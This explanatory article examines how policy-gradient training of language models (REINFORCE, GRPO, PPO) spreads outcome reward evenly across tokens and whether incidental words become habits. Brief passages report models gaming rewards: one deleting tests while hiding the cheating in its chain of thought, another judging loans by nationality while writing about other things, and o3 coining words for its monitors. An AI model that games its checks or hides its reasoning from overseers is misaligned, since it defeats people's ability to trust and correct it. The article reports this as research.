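# Spurious credit assignment in policy-gradient training: how incidental tokens become associated with success

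## How does a policy-gradient update share out credit?

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. This may also reinforce words that appeared in a high-scoring output but did not contribute to its score, which is called spurious credit assignment. Whether this creates lasting habits is an open question. The answer depends first on how the training rule divides one score among the hundreds or thousands of words in the output.

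### Tokens, rollouts and outcome rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples the next token, drawing at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. This repeats until it samples a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt and the text so far are the *state*, the choice of the next token is the *action*, and the language model is the *policy*, the rule that gives each action its probability. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, by changing the probability of the sampled tokens in proportion to how well the output did.

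One complete output sampled during training is a *rollout*. In a model trained to reason, most of the rollout is chain of thought, the working the model writes before its answer. For mathematics and code, developers commonly use a program that checks the final result and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This *outcome reward* does not score the individual steps of the working. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, Zhang (2026) puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for easy word problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. When the model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns, the total routinely passes 100,000 tokens, and the reward is often still a single number at the end.

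### The credit assignment problem

The *credit assignment problem* is working out which of many actions were responsible for a result. The name goes back to Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). At the end of a game, a chess program learns only whether it won or lost, though it made a vast number of internal decisions along the way. Minsky asked how to assign "credit for the success among the multitude of decisions".

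Minsky considered the simplest answer, which is to share credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each gets a millionth of the credit. He allowed that this can work where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, but thought the machines for which that held were correspondingly weak at solving problems. His example was a program by Friedberg that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. After every success, it made the individual instructions of the successful program more likely to appear again in the same places. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have needed. Minsky concluded that the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together, so rewarding instructions one by one should not have been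 expected to work well.

### REINFORCE, the baseline and the advantage

The policy-gradient methods now common for language models nonetheless start from equal shares. Their ancestor is REINFORCE, a class of learning rules for neural networks that Williams (1992) set out in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For a sequence of actions with one reward at the end, the rule in today's notation is

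Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Δθ is the adjustment. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the token it sampled, aₜ, after the text sₜ. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The sum runs over every token in the rollout. R is the reward, b is a number called the baseline, and α is a small step size.

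If the reward exceeds the baseline, the update makes every token in the rollout more likely to recur after the same preceding text. If the reward falls short, it makes every token less likely. The factor (R − b) is the same for all of them, but the gradients differ, so the size of the change varies by token. Language models compute a raw score for each token and convert the scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to the sampled token's raw score is 1 − p, where p is the probability it already had, so surprising tokens get a larger push than predictable ones. A token sampled at p = 0.05 gets a push of 0.95 times the common factor, while a token sampled at p = 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01 times that factor.

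Williams proved that the average of these steps points in a direction that increases the expected reward, but a step based on one rollout can point in a quite different direction. He also reported that the version for sequences was especially slow in simulations. This did not surprise him, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, a wrong rollout produces no update, and a correct one raises the probability of all its tokens whether the problem was trivial or nearly impossible. Subtracting a typical reward as a baseline makes the update depend on how the rollout's reward compares with the typical one. This does not bias the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the token just sampled. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the baseline term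 averages to zero. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Williams had no theory for choosing a good baseline, but found in experiments that one tracking recent rewards could greatly speed up learning.

Reward minus baseline is the *advantage*, and its sign and size set the direction and strength of the update. In policy-gradient theory, the term has a narrower meaning that applies to a single token at a single position. It is the expected reward after choosing that token, minus the expected reward averaged over all the tokens the policy might have chosen there. A token that doesn't change the chance of success has a true advantage of zero. The true advantages are unknown during training, so each method has to estimate them, and the estimates can be far coarser than the true values.

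### GRPO and a worked group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, gets its estimate by sampling. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a language model for mathematics, and the company DeepSeek went on to use it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt the method samples a group of G rollouts, scores them, and sets

Âᵢ,ₜ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

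as the advantage of token t in rollout i. The group's mean reward serves as the baseline, and the division by the standard deviation adjusts for how much the rewards in the group vary. The letter t appears on the left of the equation and nowhere on the right.

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, but a group of eight is easier to work through by hand. Suppose we sample eight rollouts for the same algebra problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding.

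Suppose one of the correct rollouts is 900 tokens long, and about 20 of those tokens contain the substitution that solves the problem. Each of the 900 tokens gets +1.73, including the restatement of the question, the routine arithmetic and the phrase that introduces the answer, whether or not they helped. In a wrong rollout that starts with correct algebra and then drops a minus sign, the tokens in the correct algebra get −0.58, just as the error does.

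How large these numbers are depends on how rare success was within the group:

| Correct rollouts out of eight | Mean reward | Advantage of every token in a correct rollout | Advantage of every token in a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The update reinforces a lone success on a hard problem most strongly. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

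Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state the uniformity as a theorem. Under an outcome reward all intermediate rewards are zero, so if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the reward still to come is the same rᵢ at every position t in the rollout. The group mean is also the same at every position, so the difference between the two does not depend on t. This was already visible in the original formula, but the derivation helps explain where the uniformity comes from. GRPO is REINFORCE with a particular baseline, so it inherits the even spreading that Williams described. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO assigns credit between rollouts but not within them. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, describe the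 problem as a mismatch of granularity, since the gradient acts on single tokens while the reward covers the whole sequence.

The theorem leaves out two parts of the full GRPO objective, clipping and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Clipping limits how much a round of training gains from moving a token's probability away from its earlier value. Both parts act on each token separately, so the update is not perfectly even across a rollout's tokens, but neither part depends on whether a token helped.

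Implementations also differ in how they adjust for length. The original objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in the 900-token solution gets a weight of 1.73 / 900. This is almost exactly Minsky's equal fraction. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) notes that commonly used training software now divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead. Under either convention, all the tokens in a rollout have the same weight.

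Sullivan and Koller also found that credit is not always uniform within a rollout. Rollouts for the same prompt often begin with the same words, and their updates to those shared tokens add up. If one correct and three wrong rollouts in the group of eight share an opening sentence, the pushes on that sentence are +1.73 and three times −0.58, which cancel. They should cancel, because the opening led to success one time in four, which is the group's average. Sullivan and Koller prove that, with the newer length convention and a single update per batch, GRPO is equivalent to a method that scores each shared stretch by the mean reward of the rollouts containing it. When they trained a small reasoning model with groups of six, all but twelve of 6,700 groups had some overlap, and the overlaps grew during training. However, even a short overlap counts towards that figure, and once a rollout diverges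 from all the others, its remaining tokens all get the same credit.

### What a learned value function adds

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), can in principle tell the tokens of a single rollout apart. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and it later became a standard way to fine-tune language models. PPO uses a learned *value function*, or critic, to estimate the reward to expect from each state onward. In language-model training, the critic is usually a second neural network. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability that a continuation of the text so far will end in a correct answer, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *TPPO*. PPO uses the critic's estimate as the baseline, so the baseline changes along the rollout,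 and the advantage changes with it.

Suppose the critic is perfect. A correct rollout starts with a 0.25 chance of success, stays there until one key token raises the chance to 0.95, and then stays at 0.95 until the checker confirms the answer. PPO has a setting, λ, that controls how much later steps count toward each token's advantage estimate. At λ = 0, each token gets the change in value it caused: +0.70 for the key token, +0.05 for the last one, and zero for the rest. At λ = 1, each token gets the final reward minus the value just before it, so tokens up to and including the key one get +0.75 and later ones get +0.05. Within a single rollout, then, even a perfect critic still gives credit to tokens that didn't change the chance of success when λ is 1, though it reduces the credit for those after the key token.

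Real critics are far from perfect. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value function partly because it is typically another model about as large as the one being trained, which adds memory and compute, and partly because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to learn accurate values at every token. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues later found evidence of the second problem in *VinePPO* (2024), using models trained on mathematics problems. They returned to intermediate points in a rollout by feeding the partial text back to the model, then sampled many continuations from each point and counted how often they succeeded. Most reasoning steps left the chance of success about the same, so an accurate critic would give them little credit at λ = 0. The critics that PPO had learned barely beat random guessing at ranking alternative next steps.

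Wang and colleagues also compared critics with sampled continuations, but checked only whether the critic got the direction of change right between successive points in a rollout. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint they evaluated and 45.91% at the last. In one rollout, a false claim cut the measured chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose slightly. Measurement noise could explain some of the errors, because the direction of a tiny change is hard to establish by sampling. But in a separate test with the policy held fixed, a standard critic still reached only 51.19% accuracy on the intervals where the measured change stood out from the noise. PPO's credit varies from token to token, but these figures suggest that the variation is a poor guide to which tokens mattered.

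## How could a stumble be reinforced by accident?

If every token in a successful rollout gets the same credit, a meaningless slip gets it too and might become a habit. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), a post by the user 1a3orn on the forum LessWrong, lists six possible causes of the strange chains of thought that some models produce after long reinforcement learning. The causes could operate together. One is that some of the odd words are *spandrels*, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products of selection for something else. On this account, the words do nothing, and training made them common only because they happened to appear alongside good reasoning.

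### The red socks

1a3orn's analogy is an athlete who wins some important games, notices that they wore the same red socks each time, and starts wearing them to every important game. 1a3orn doesn't dismiss this as stupid, since the socks are probably harmless and people who succeed often don't know why.

The athlete can at least ask how socks could affect a match, or remember losing in the same pair. A policy-gradient update has no such step. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a person who finds a solution goes back over it and judges which parts went well, whereas in reinforcement learning "every single token gets upweighted" when the answer is right. Karpathy was mostly worried about wrong turns that a model takes before it reaches the right answer. A repeated word may neither help nor harm, but the update upweights it too.

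### From one slip to a habit

1a3orn's account, with its steps spelled out, runs as follows:

1. The model samples a group of rollouts for a long, difficult problem, and one of them contains good reasoning.
2. Just after the good reasoning, the model happens to repeat a word.
3. The rollout reaches the correct answer, because of the reasoning.
4. The update makes each token in the rollout more likely after the text that preceded it. The good reasoning becomes more likely, and so does the repetition that followed it.
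5. The next time the model reasons in a similar way, it is slightly more likely to repeat the word. If that rollout also succeeds, the repetition gets another push.

In the fourth step, surprising tokens get larger pushes than predictable ones. When a stumble with a probability of 1% occurs in a successful rollout, it gets roughly a hundred times the push of a routine token with a probability of 99%.

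*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) has a formula that isolates the accidental part. Suppose that the advantage of a rollout is the sum of contributions from its tokens, with aₜ as the contribution of token t. The update for that token is then

ĝₜ = aₜ ∇ log πₜ + (Σ_{τ≠t} a_τ) ∇ log πₜ

The term with aₜ comes from the token's own contribution. The term with the sum comes from the contributions of all the other tokens, and the paper calls it "aliased credit". A token with no causal effect has an aₜ of zero, so its whole update is aliased credit. Nobody can observe these contributions, and they need not simply add up, as Minsky's point about instructions that only work together suggests. But the formula shows that a token can get a large update without contributing anything.

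The fifth step depends on generalisation. Two long rollouts will almost never be identical up to the stumble, so reinforcement in one context has to carry over to similar ones. Some carry-over is expected because the same parameters produce every prediction, but how far a stumble after one piece of algebra would spread to other algebra is an empirical question. Mishra and colleagues suggest that uniform credit leads GRPO to reinforce successful sequences as whole templates instead of separating their parts. That would help a stumble spread along with the reasoning around it, but they offer this as an interpretation of their theorem and did not test it.

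### Twenty pushes on a one-percent stumble

To see how quickly this could add up, suppose a model repeats a word 1% of the time at a certain kind of point in its reasoning. That probability equals −4.60 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Log-odds make the calculation easier because a change to a token's raw score adds directly to them. Suppose also that each successful rollout containing the stumble adds 0.1 to the log-odds. The 0.1 is only illustrative, since the true size depends on the training settings.

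| Number of pushes | Log-odds of the stumble | Probability of the stumble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.0% |
| 1 | −4.50 | 1.1% |
| 10 | −3.60 | 2.7% |
| 20 | −2.60 | 6.9% |
| 40 | −0.60 | 36% |
| 60 | +1.40 | 80% |

One push is hardly noticeable. Twenty pushes take the stumble to about 7%, and forty take it to more than a third.

The pushes also come faster over time, because each one makes the stumble more common and so more likely to appear in a successful rollout. If a quarter of rollouts succeed and each has one chance to stumble, the first push takes about 400 rollouts on average. The first twenty pushes take about 3,700 rollouts, and the next twenty take fewer than 600.

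All of this assumes that nothing lowers the stumble's probability, an assumption that needs testing. Rollouts that stumble and then fail would lower it, and so would successful rollouts in which the model reached the same point and wrote something else. The table omits both effects, so it shows what would happen if training only reinforced the stumble, but gives no evidence that training works this way.

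### Why useless text might stay

Caleb Biddulph (2025) had already made a similar but more general argument in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*. Biddulph used to assume that reinforcement learning would make chains of thought so efficient that every token was directly useful, but came to see the method as too crude for that. It reinforces text that correlated with reward during training, whether or not the text caused the reward. Biddulph advises anyone reading a strange chain of thought to ask why text like it correlated with high reward, rather than assume that it helped the model reach its answer.

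Suppose two rollouts reach the same correct answer, but one includes fifty tokens that did nothing. An outcome reward gives both rollouts a 1. Because the useless tokens don't lower the reward, it doesn't train the model to remove them.

In one of Biddulph's examples, OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat by deleting the tests. When the training also penalised open mention of cheating in the chain of thought, the model wrote long apparent attempts at the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph guesses that the attempts were left over from when the model really was trying to solve the problem, and that nothing removed them once they stopped mattering. Biddulph calls such leftovers *vestigial reasoning*, and also sees them in an experiment from *Do models say what they learn* (Arditi and colleagues, 2025), in which a model learned to judge loan applications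 by nationality while writing about other things.

This explains why text persists better than it explains why text spreads. The long attempts at programming problems were probably common from the start of training, so they only had to persist. A repeated word starts out rare, and to become common it needs a run of updates that favour it as well as a lack of pressure against it. 1a3orn's account adds those updates.

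Useless text does reduce reward if developers penalize length. A commenter on Biddulph's post guessed that a length penalty would mostly eliminate vestigial reasoning. Biddulph agreed that it probably would, but advised against one because it would also encourage the model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer tokens. Some developers use such penalties, including DeepSeek for its V3.2 model, as 1a3orn noted in a later post, *The unintelligibility is ours*. Even without a penalty, a rollout that runs out of space before it reaches an answer gets no reward. Both effects would discourage thousands of wasted tokens much more strongly than one repeated word in a rollout of 10,000 tokens.

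Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, offer some evidence that outcome rewards leave unused text in place. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured how much its answers depended on its chain of thought. They cut the chain short at every token in turn, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full chain. A score of zero means cutting the chain made no difference. The score fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18.

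They also trained a second model to answer without a chain of thought. On tasks where the first model's chain ended up having little influence on the answer and giving an outside reader little information, the two models' accuracy differed by about five percentage points on average, slightly in favour of answering directly. The reward had evidently not removed unnecessary reasoning. However, the experiment concerns whole chains of thought, which the model was already producing before this training, so it supports Biddulph's point about persistence more than 1a3orn's point about growth.

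### Reinforced, idle, and idle by accident

People often confuse three claims about an odd token: that training reinforced it, that it has no causal effect, and that it has no causal effect because it was reinforced by accident. One of these claims can be true without the others.

Training *reinforces* a token when its updates make that token more likely. A rise in the token's frequency is evidence of reinforcement, but only weak evidence about whether the token is useful. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked several unusual terms through part of the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare early on but became more common during training, and they came to refer more often to whoever or whatever might be monitoring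 or grading the model. This looks more like words acquiring a meaning than like an accident. Schoen and Nitishinskaya contrast these terms with "disclaim" and "illusions", which sometimes appear in o3's more degenerate passages.

A token is *idle* if it has no present effect on the chance of success, compared with what the model would otherwise have written. 1a3orn considers spandrels idle, and so predicts that removing them should hurt performance very little or not at all. But a token that first appeared by accident could still be useful. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, a researcher with the user name Jozdien favoured a version in which the odd tokens carry none of the reasoning but still help a little, perhaps by giving the model extra rounds of computation. Jozdien would expect somewhat worse performance without them. 1a3orn also allows that a token might begin as an accident, later help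 the model break out of a repetitive line of thought, and eventually become part of real reasoning. A test on the finished model would then show that the token is useful, even though it began as an accident.

The hardest of the three claims to establish is that a token is *idle because of how training reinforced it*, since idle text can have other origins. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, tasks where the chain of thought had little influence before training tended to be those where it had little influence afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40, so some of the idle text may have been idle from the start. On other tasks, the model may have used its reasoning at first and then learned to manage without it. Neither explanation involves a stumble being reinforced because it happened to appear in a successful rollout. To show that accidental credit was responsible, researchers would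 need training records in which a token starts out rare, makes no difference to success, and still becomes more common through updates from rollouts that succeeded for other reasons.

Part of the argument for spandrels is that some passages, such as 1a3orn's example "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", are hard to read as thought at all. If that impression is right, it is evidence that the words are idle, but not of how they got there. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, Bronson Schoen reported that o3's extreme repetitions seem to come mostly from safety training, which followed the reinforcement learning for capabilities and included training directly on examples of chains of thought. In the same discussion, Biddulph compared o3's strange wording to the gradual drift of a language, with nothing holding the model to a human style.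 If Schoen is right, accidental credit from correct answers may have contributed little to the best-known repetitions, even if they are entirely idle.

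## Does accidental credit average out?

The table of pushes in the previous section left out successful rollouts that reach the same kind of point and continue without stumbling. Each of these makes the stumble slightly less likely. The main objection to the spandrel account is that, when the stumble has no effect on success, these decreases exactly cancel the increases on average.

### Why the expected update is zero

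Take one point in a rollout. Let s be the text so far, a the token that the model samples next, and Â the advantage that the rollout eventually gets. The push on this choice is Â · ∇ log π(a | s). If the choice is idle, the chance of success is the same whichever token the model samples. The advantage is then statistically independent of the choice, and the average of the product is the product of the averages:

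E[Â · ∇ log π(a | s)] = E[Â] · E[∇ log π(a | s)]

The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities add up to one:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇ 1 = 0

Mishra and colleagues use this identity to show that a baseline does not bias the update. An idle token affects neither the baseline nor the reward, so the reward's contribution to that token's update also averages to zero.

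This still holds if the reasoning before the stumble was good and the baseline doesn't account for it. In the earlier group of eight, the mean reward was 0.25 and the standard deviation was 0.433. If good reasoning has already raised one rollout's chance of success to 0.95, its average advantage from that point is (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.62, so the update will probably reinforce whatever the model writes next. But the average advantage is the same whether or not the model stumbles. Reinforcing either the stumble or the fluent alternative makes the other less likely, and these effects cancel when weighted by how often each continuation occurs.

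The average is zero for each parameter separately. An idle choice therefore has no average effect on the parameters shared with other contexts, however widely an update generalises.

All this describes the plain update, averaged over every rollout the model might produce. The next section covers several ways in which practical training rules differ from the plain update.

### The one-percent stumble with both outcomes counted

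The stumble from the previous section illustrates the cancellation. We can treat it as a choice between stumbling, with probability 0.01, and continuing fluently, with probability 0.99. With only two options, the log-odds are the difference between their raw scores. Let h be the step size and A the advantage.

If the model stumbles, the update raises the stumble's score by 0.99hA and lowers the other score by the same amount, so the log-odds of stumbling rise by 1.98hA. If it continues fluently, each score moves by only 0.01hA, and the log-odds fall by 0.02hA.

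| What the model samples | Probability | Change in the log-odds of stumbling | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stumble | 0.01 | +1.98hA | +0.0198hA |
| The fluent continuation | 0.99 | −0.02hA | −0.0198hA |
| Average | | | 0 |

The earlier table assumed that each push added 0.1 to the log-odds, which corresponds to an hA of about 0.05. Every successful rollout that passes the same point without stumbling then lowers the log-odds by about 0.001. Out of 100 successes, one stumbles and adds 0.1, and the other 99 together subtract 0.1. The table showed a climb from 1% to 80% only because it left out these decreases. For failed rollouts, all the signs are reversed, and the average change is also zero.

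If the stumble did affect success, the average change would be 2p(1 − p)h times the difference between the mean advantage after stumbling and the mean advantage after continuing fluently, where p is the probability of stumbling. So even though each rollout spreads its credit evenly, the update averaged over many rollouts reflects the difference between stumbling and what the model would otherwise have written. A single rollout gives almost no information about that difference.

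### What finite samples leave behind

Training uses a limited number of rollouts, so the pushes rarely cancel exactly. Instead, the log-odds of stumbling follow a random walk with no preferred direction.

We can estimate how far the log-odds drift. The typical size of one step is 2√(p(1 − p)) · hA, which is about 0.01 for a 1% stumble with an hA of 0.05. Random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so after 10,000 visits to such points the log-odds will typically have moved by about 1. That would take the stumble from 1% either up to roughly 2.7% or down to roughly 0.4%. The estimate is rough because the steps get larger as the stumble becomes more common, and the step size is only illustrative.

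The two outcomes average about 1.5% rather than 1%, because a rise of 1 in the log-odds adds more probability than an equal fall removes. A model has many possible stumbles. Most would stay rare under this process, but a few could drift up far enough for readers to notice. This would be a weaker version of the spandrel account, in which idle habits arise by luck and training doesn't favour them. A similar process in biology is called genetic drift.

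A baseline that ignores the quality of the reasoning so far makes the steps of the walk larger but doesn't bias it. With a 0.95 chance of success and a baseline of 0.25, the average squared difference between reward and baseline is about 0.54. With a baseline of 0.95, which a perfect critic would supply, it is 0.0475. Step size scales with the square root of this quantity, so the steps are about 3.4 times as large with the cruder baseline.

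### Does the walk settle?

Most of the relevant theory concerns *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and gets a reward each time. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed that low and high baselines lead to different behaviour even when the noise is equal. If most rewards exceed the baseline, sampling an option makes it more likely whatever its quality, so the learner tends to sample it again and reinforce it again. They call this *committal* behaviour. With a high baseline, the learner instead keeps moving away from whatever it just tried.

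In one test by Chung and colleagues, one option always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. The baseline was −1, so whichever option was sampled became more likely. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled option, and between 5% and 22% of 100 runs ended up on the option with zero reward, depending on the step size. They proved that the ordinary policy gradient eventually settles on the better option with any baseline, although in their experiments runs could stay near the worse one for a long time. A GRPO rollout that has just completed some good reasoning is in the same committal situation, since most of the rewards from that point exceed the group mean.

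*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) considers an ordinary update when the learner happens to sample the same option every time. After t updates, the total probability of the other options shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, which is slow enough for them to keep turning up. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary update, with a constant step size and no baseline, goes on sampling at least two options forever. If the stumble and the fluent continuation are the only two options, both will therefore keep appearing.

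These papers mostly assume that the options have different rewards, and *Small steps no more* leaves ties as an open problem for its main theorem. An exact tie between two options is simpler. The expected change in the log-odds is zero at every step, and the steps are bounded but don't shrink to zero near any fixed value. By a standard theorem, the log-odds then never settle and eventually pass any bound in both directions.

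Accidental credit may take far longer to average out than any training run lasts, however. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that the noise in the update shrinks towards zero as one option approaches certainty. This makes a rare incidental habit slow to become common, but one that had somehow reached 99% would be just as slow to disappear, and could outlast training even if nothing favoured it.

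### When a common option crowds out a rare one

The balance changes if some alternatives at the same point are harmful. Suppose the model continues fluently 89% of the time, stumbles 1% of the time and makes a fatal error 10% of the time. The chance of success is 0.95 after either harmless option and zero after the error, so the average is 0.855. The expected update changes each option's raw score by h times its probability times the difference between its chance of success and the average. The fluent continuation gains 0.085h, while the stumble gains only 0.001h. The stumble's probability therefore falls, even though it is better than average, because the fluent continuation's raw score rises so much more.

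Mei and colleagues describe this as self-reinforcing because, when two options are equally good and both beat the average, the more common one pulls further ahead. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derived a similar result for GRPO, treating whole solutions as the options. If a group contains some failures, the expected gap between two correct solutions widens in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. They confirmed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where the initially most likely one took over. When the outputs started out equally likely, chance determined which one took over.

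*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that, in a bandit with several equally good options and one bad one, REINFORCE and GRPO end up on a single good option with probability 1. One step of the proof is doubtful, because it shows that a quantity is large on average and infers that its reciprocal is small on average, which doesn't follow in general. The paper also studies REINFORCE with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If that process settles, the good options keep the proportions they started with, so a 1% stumble would return to about 1% of the harmless choices. Some training recipes leave this penalty out.

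Crowding out mostly counts against the spandrel account. When a slip starts at 1%, crowding out favours the fluent alternative, which is about a hundred times more common. Crowding out could help an idle phrase that started nearly as common as its rivals, such as one of several stock ways to introduce a calculation.

### More stumbles without a stronger habit

Idle text can also become more common even if the model is no more likely to produce it in any given context. Suppose good reasoning appears in 20% of rollouts, a tenth of good reasoning is followed by a stumble, and stumbles never occur elsewhere, so 2% of rollouts contain one. If training raises good reasoning to 80% and a tenth of it is still followed by a stumble, stumbles rise to 8%.

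The number of stumbles quadruples after training, but their *conditional frequency*, the chance of a stumble given that good reasoning has just occurred, is 10% both before and after. The zero-expectation result applies only to the conditional frequency. It does not limit how often the model reaches the points where it tends to stumble.

Success can make an incidental token more common in this way, which biologists would recognise as a kind of hitchhiking. But if 10% of good reasoning leads to a stumble, this effect can't raise the overall rate above 10% of rollouts, however good the model becomes. Longer rollouts can raise the count further by giving the model more chances to stumble, again without strengthening the habit. Because a rising count of the word doesn't show that the habit has strengthened, researchers would have to compare the model's probability of stumbling after similar text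 early and late in training.

### The cancellation hypothesis

The averaging argument does not show how much cancellation occurs in a batch of real rollouts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* by recording the probability of every token in a batch just before and after a single GRPO update. They used three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with eight rollouts per prompt.

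Cheng and colleagues found that the probabilities of nearly half of all tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, which they call *token flipping*. The proportions of tokens that became more and less likely were very similar in correct and wrong rollouts. If each token had followed its own advantage, most would have become more likely in correct rollouts and less likely in wrong ones. Token flipping mostly disappeared when they left the wrong rollouts out of the update, which suggests that it comes from interactions between correct and wrong rollouts.

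Their explanation starts from the fact that all tokens share the same parameters. To a first approximation, the change in the log-probability of token j is

Δ log pⱼ ≈ (η / N) · (Aⱼ‖gⱼ‖² + Σ_{k≠j} Aₖ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩)

Here η is the step size, N is the number of tokens in the batch, A is the advantage of the token's rollout, and g is the gradient of the token's log-probability. The term with Aⱼ is the push from the token's own advantage. The sum is the *coupling*, the combined side effects of every other token's push. The inner product ⟨gⱼ, gₖ⟩ is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so raising one token's probability also raises the other's.

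Cheng and colleagues split this inner product into two factors, using only the last layer of the network. One measures how similarly the network represents the two preceding texts. The other depends on the output probabilities, and when j and k are the same word or word part, it is roughly (1 − pⱼ)(1 − pₖ). This is about 0.98 if both occurrences had a probability of 0.01, and 0.0001 if both had a probability of 0.99. Coupling is therefore strongest between repeated uses of the same token when the model assigned it a low probability each time.

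A stumble is this kind of token, so an update that makes one stumble more or less likely will tend to do the same to others. This supports the step in 1a3orn's account where a reinforced stumble spreads to similar contexts. But penalizing stumbles in failed rollouts also makes those in successful rollouts less likely.

The paper treats coupling between different tokens as negligible. This is usually reasonable for any single pair, but the total can matter. In the two-way example, each fluent continuation lowers the log-odds of the stumble by only 0.02hA, but 99 of these small decreases together balance the one large increase.

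To test the coupling formula, Cheng and colleagues removed selected tokens from the update and measured how another token's probability changed. When they removed random tokens, those tokens had been raising the other token's probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. When they removed uses of the same token that the model had also given a low probability, the figure was about 75%. When only one of these two conditions was met, it was 66% or 43%, depending on which one. These tests used plain gradient steps instead of Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradients. The last-layer approximation agreed with the full update on the direction of change for only about 70% of tokens.

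### What gets through the filter

From this coupling, Cheng and colleagues derive a kind of filter. Let mᵢ measure how strongly rollout i pushes in some direction, such as towards a particular word. The total push in that direction is

S = Σᵢ Âᵢ mᵢ = Σᵢ Âᵢ (mᵢ − m̄)

where m̄ is the group's average. The two sums are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero. S is proportional to the covariance between the advantage and the presence of the word, so a word that is equally common in correct and wrong rollouts gets no net push.

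The first section described this cancellation for openings shared by several rollouts. It can also happen when a word appears at different points in different rollouts, as long as the contexts are similar enough for the pushes to combine. Cancellation makes the whole update smaller and less noisy, which should slow random drift.

Two experiments suggest that the filter removes mostly unhelpful material. In one, Cheng and colleagues started from the same model and batch, and compared an update from correct rollouts alone with the normal update from all rollouts. The gains went mainly to template and formatting tokens when only correct rollouts were used, but shifted towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning when wrong rollouts were included. Successful rollouts seem to reinforce their incidental features when used alone, and failed rollouts undo much of this.

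The other experiment measured whether individual tokens helped. For each sampled token, the researchers had the model finish the rollout 256 times from just before the token and 256 times from just after it, then compared the success rates. Tokens that the update had made more likely were more valuable on average than those it had made less likely, whether they came from correct or wrong rollouts. The gap grew with larger batches and more rollouts per prompt. But it was only on the order of thousandths in the probability of success, so many of the tokens that became more likely could have had no effect.

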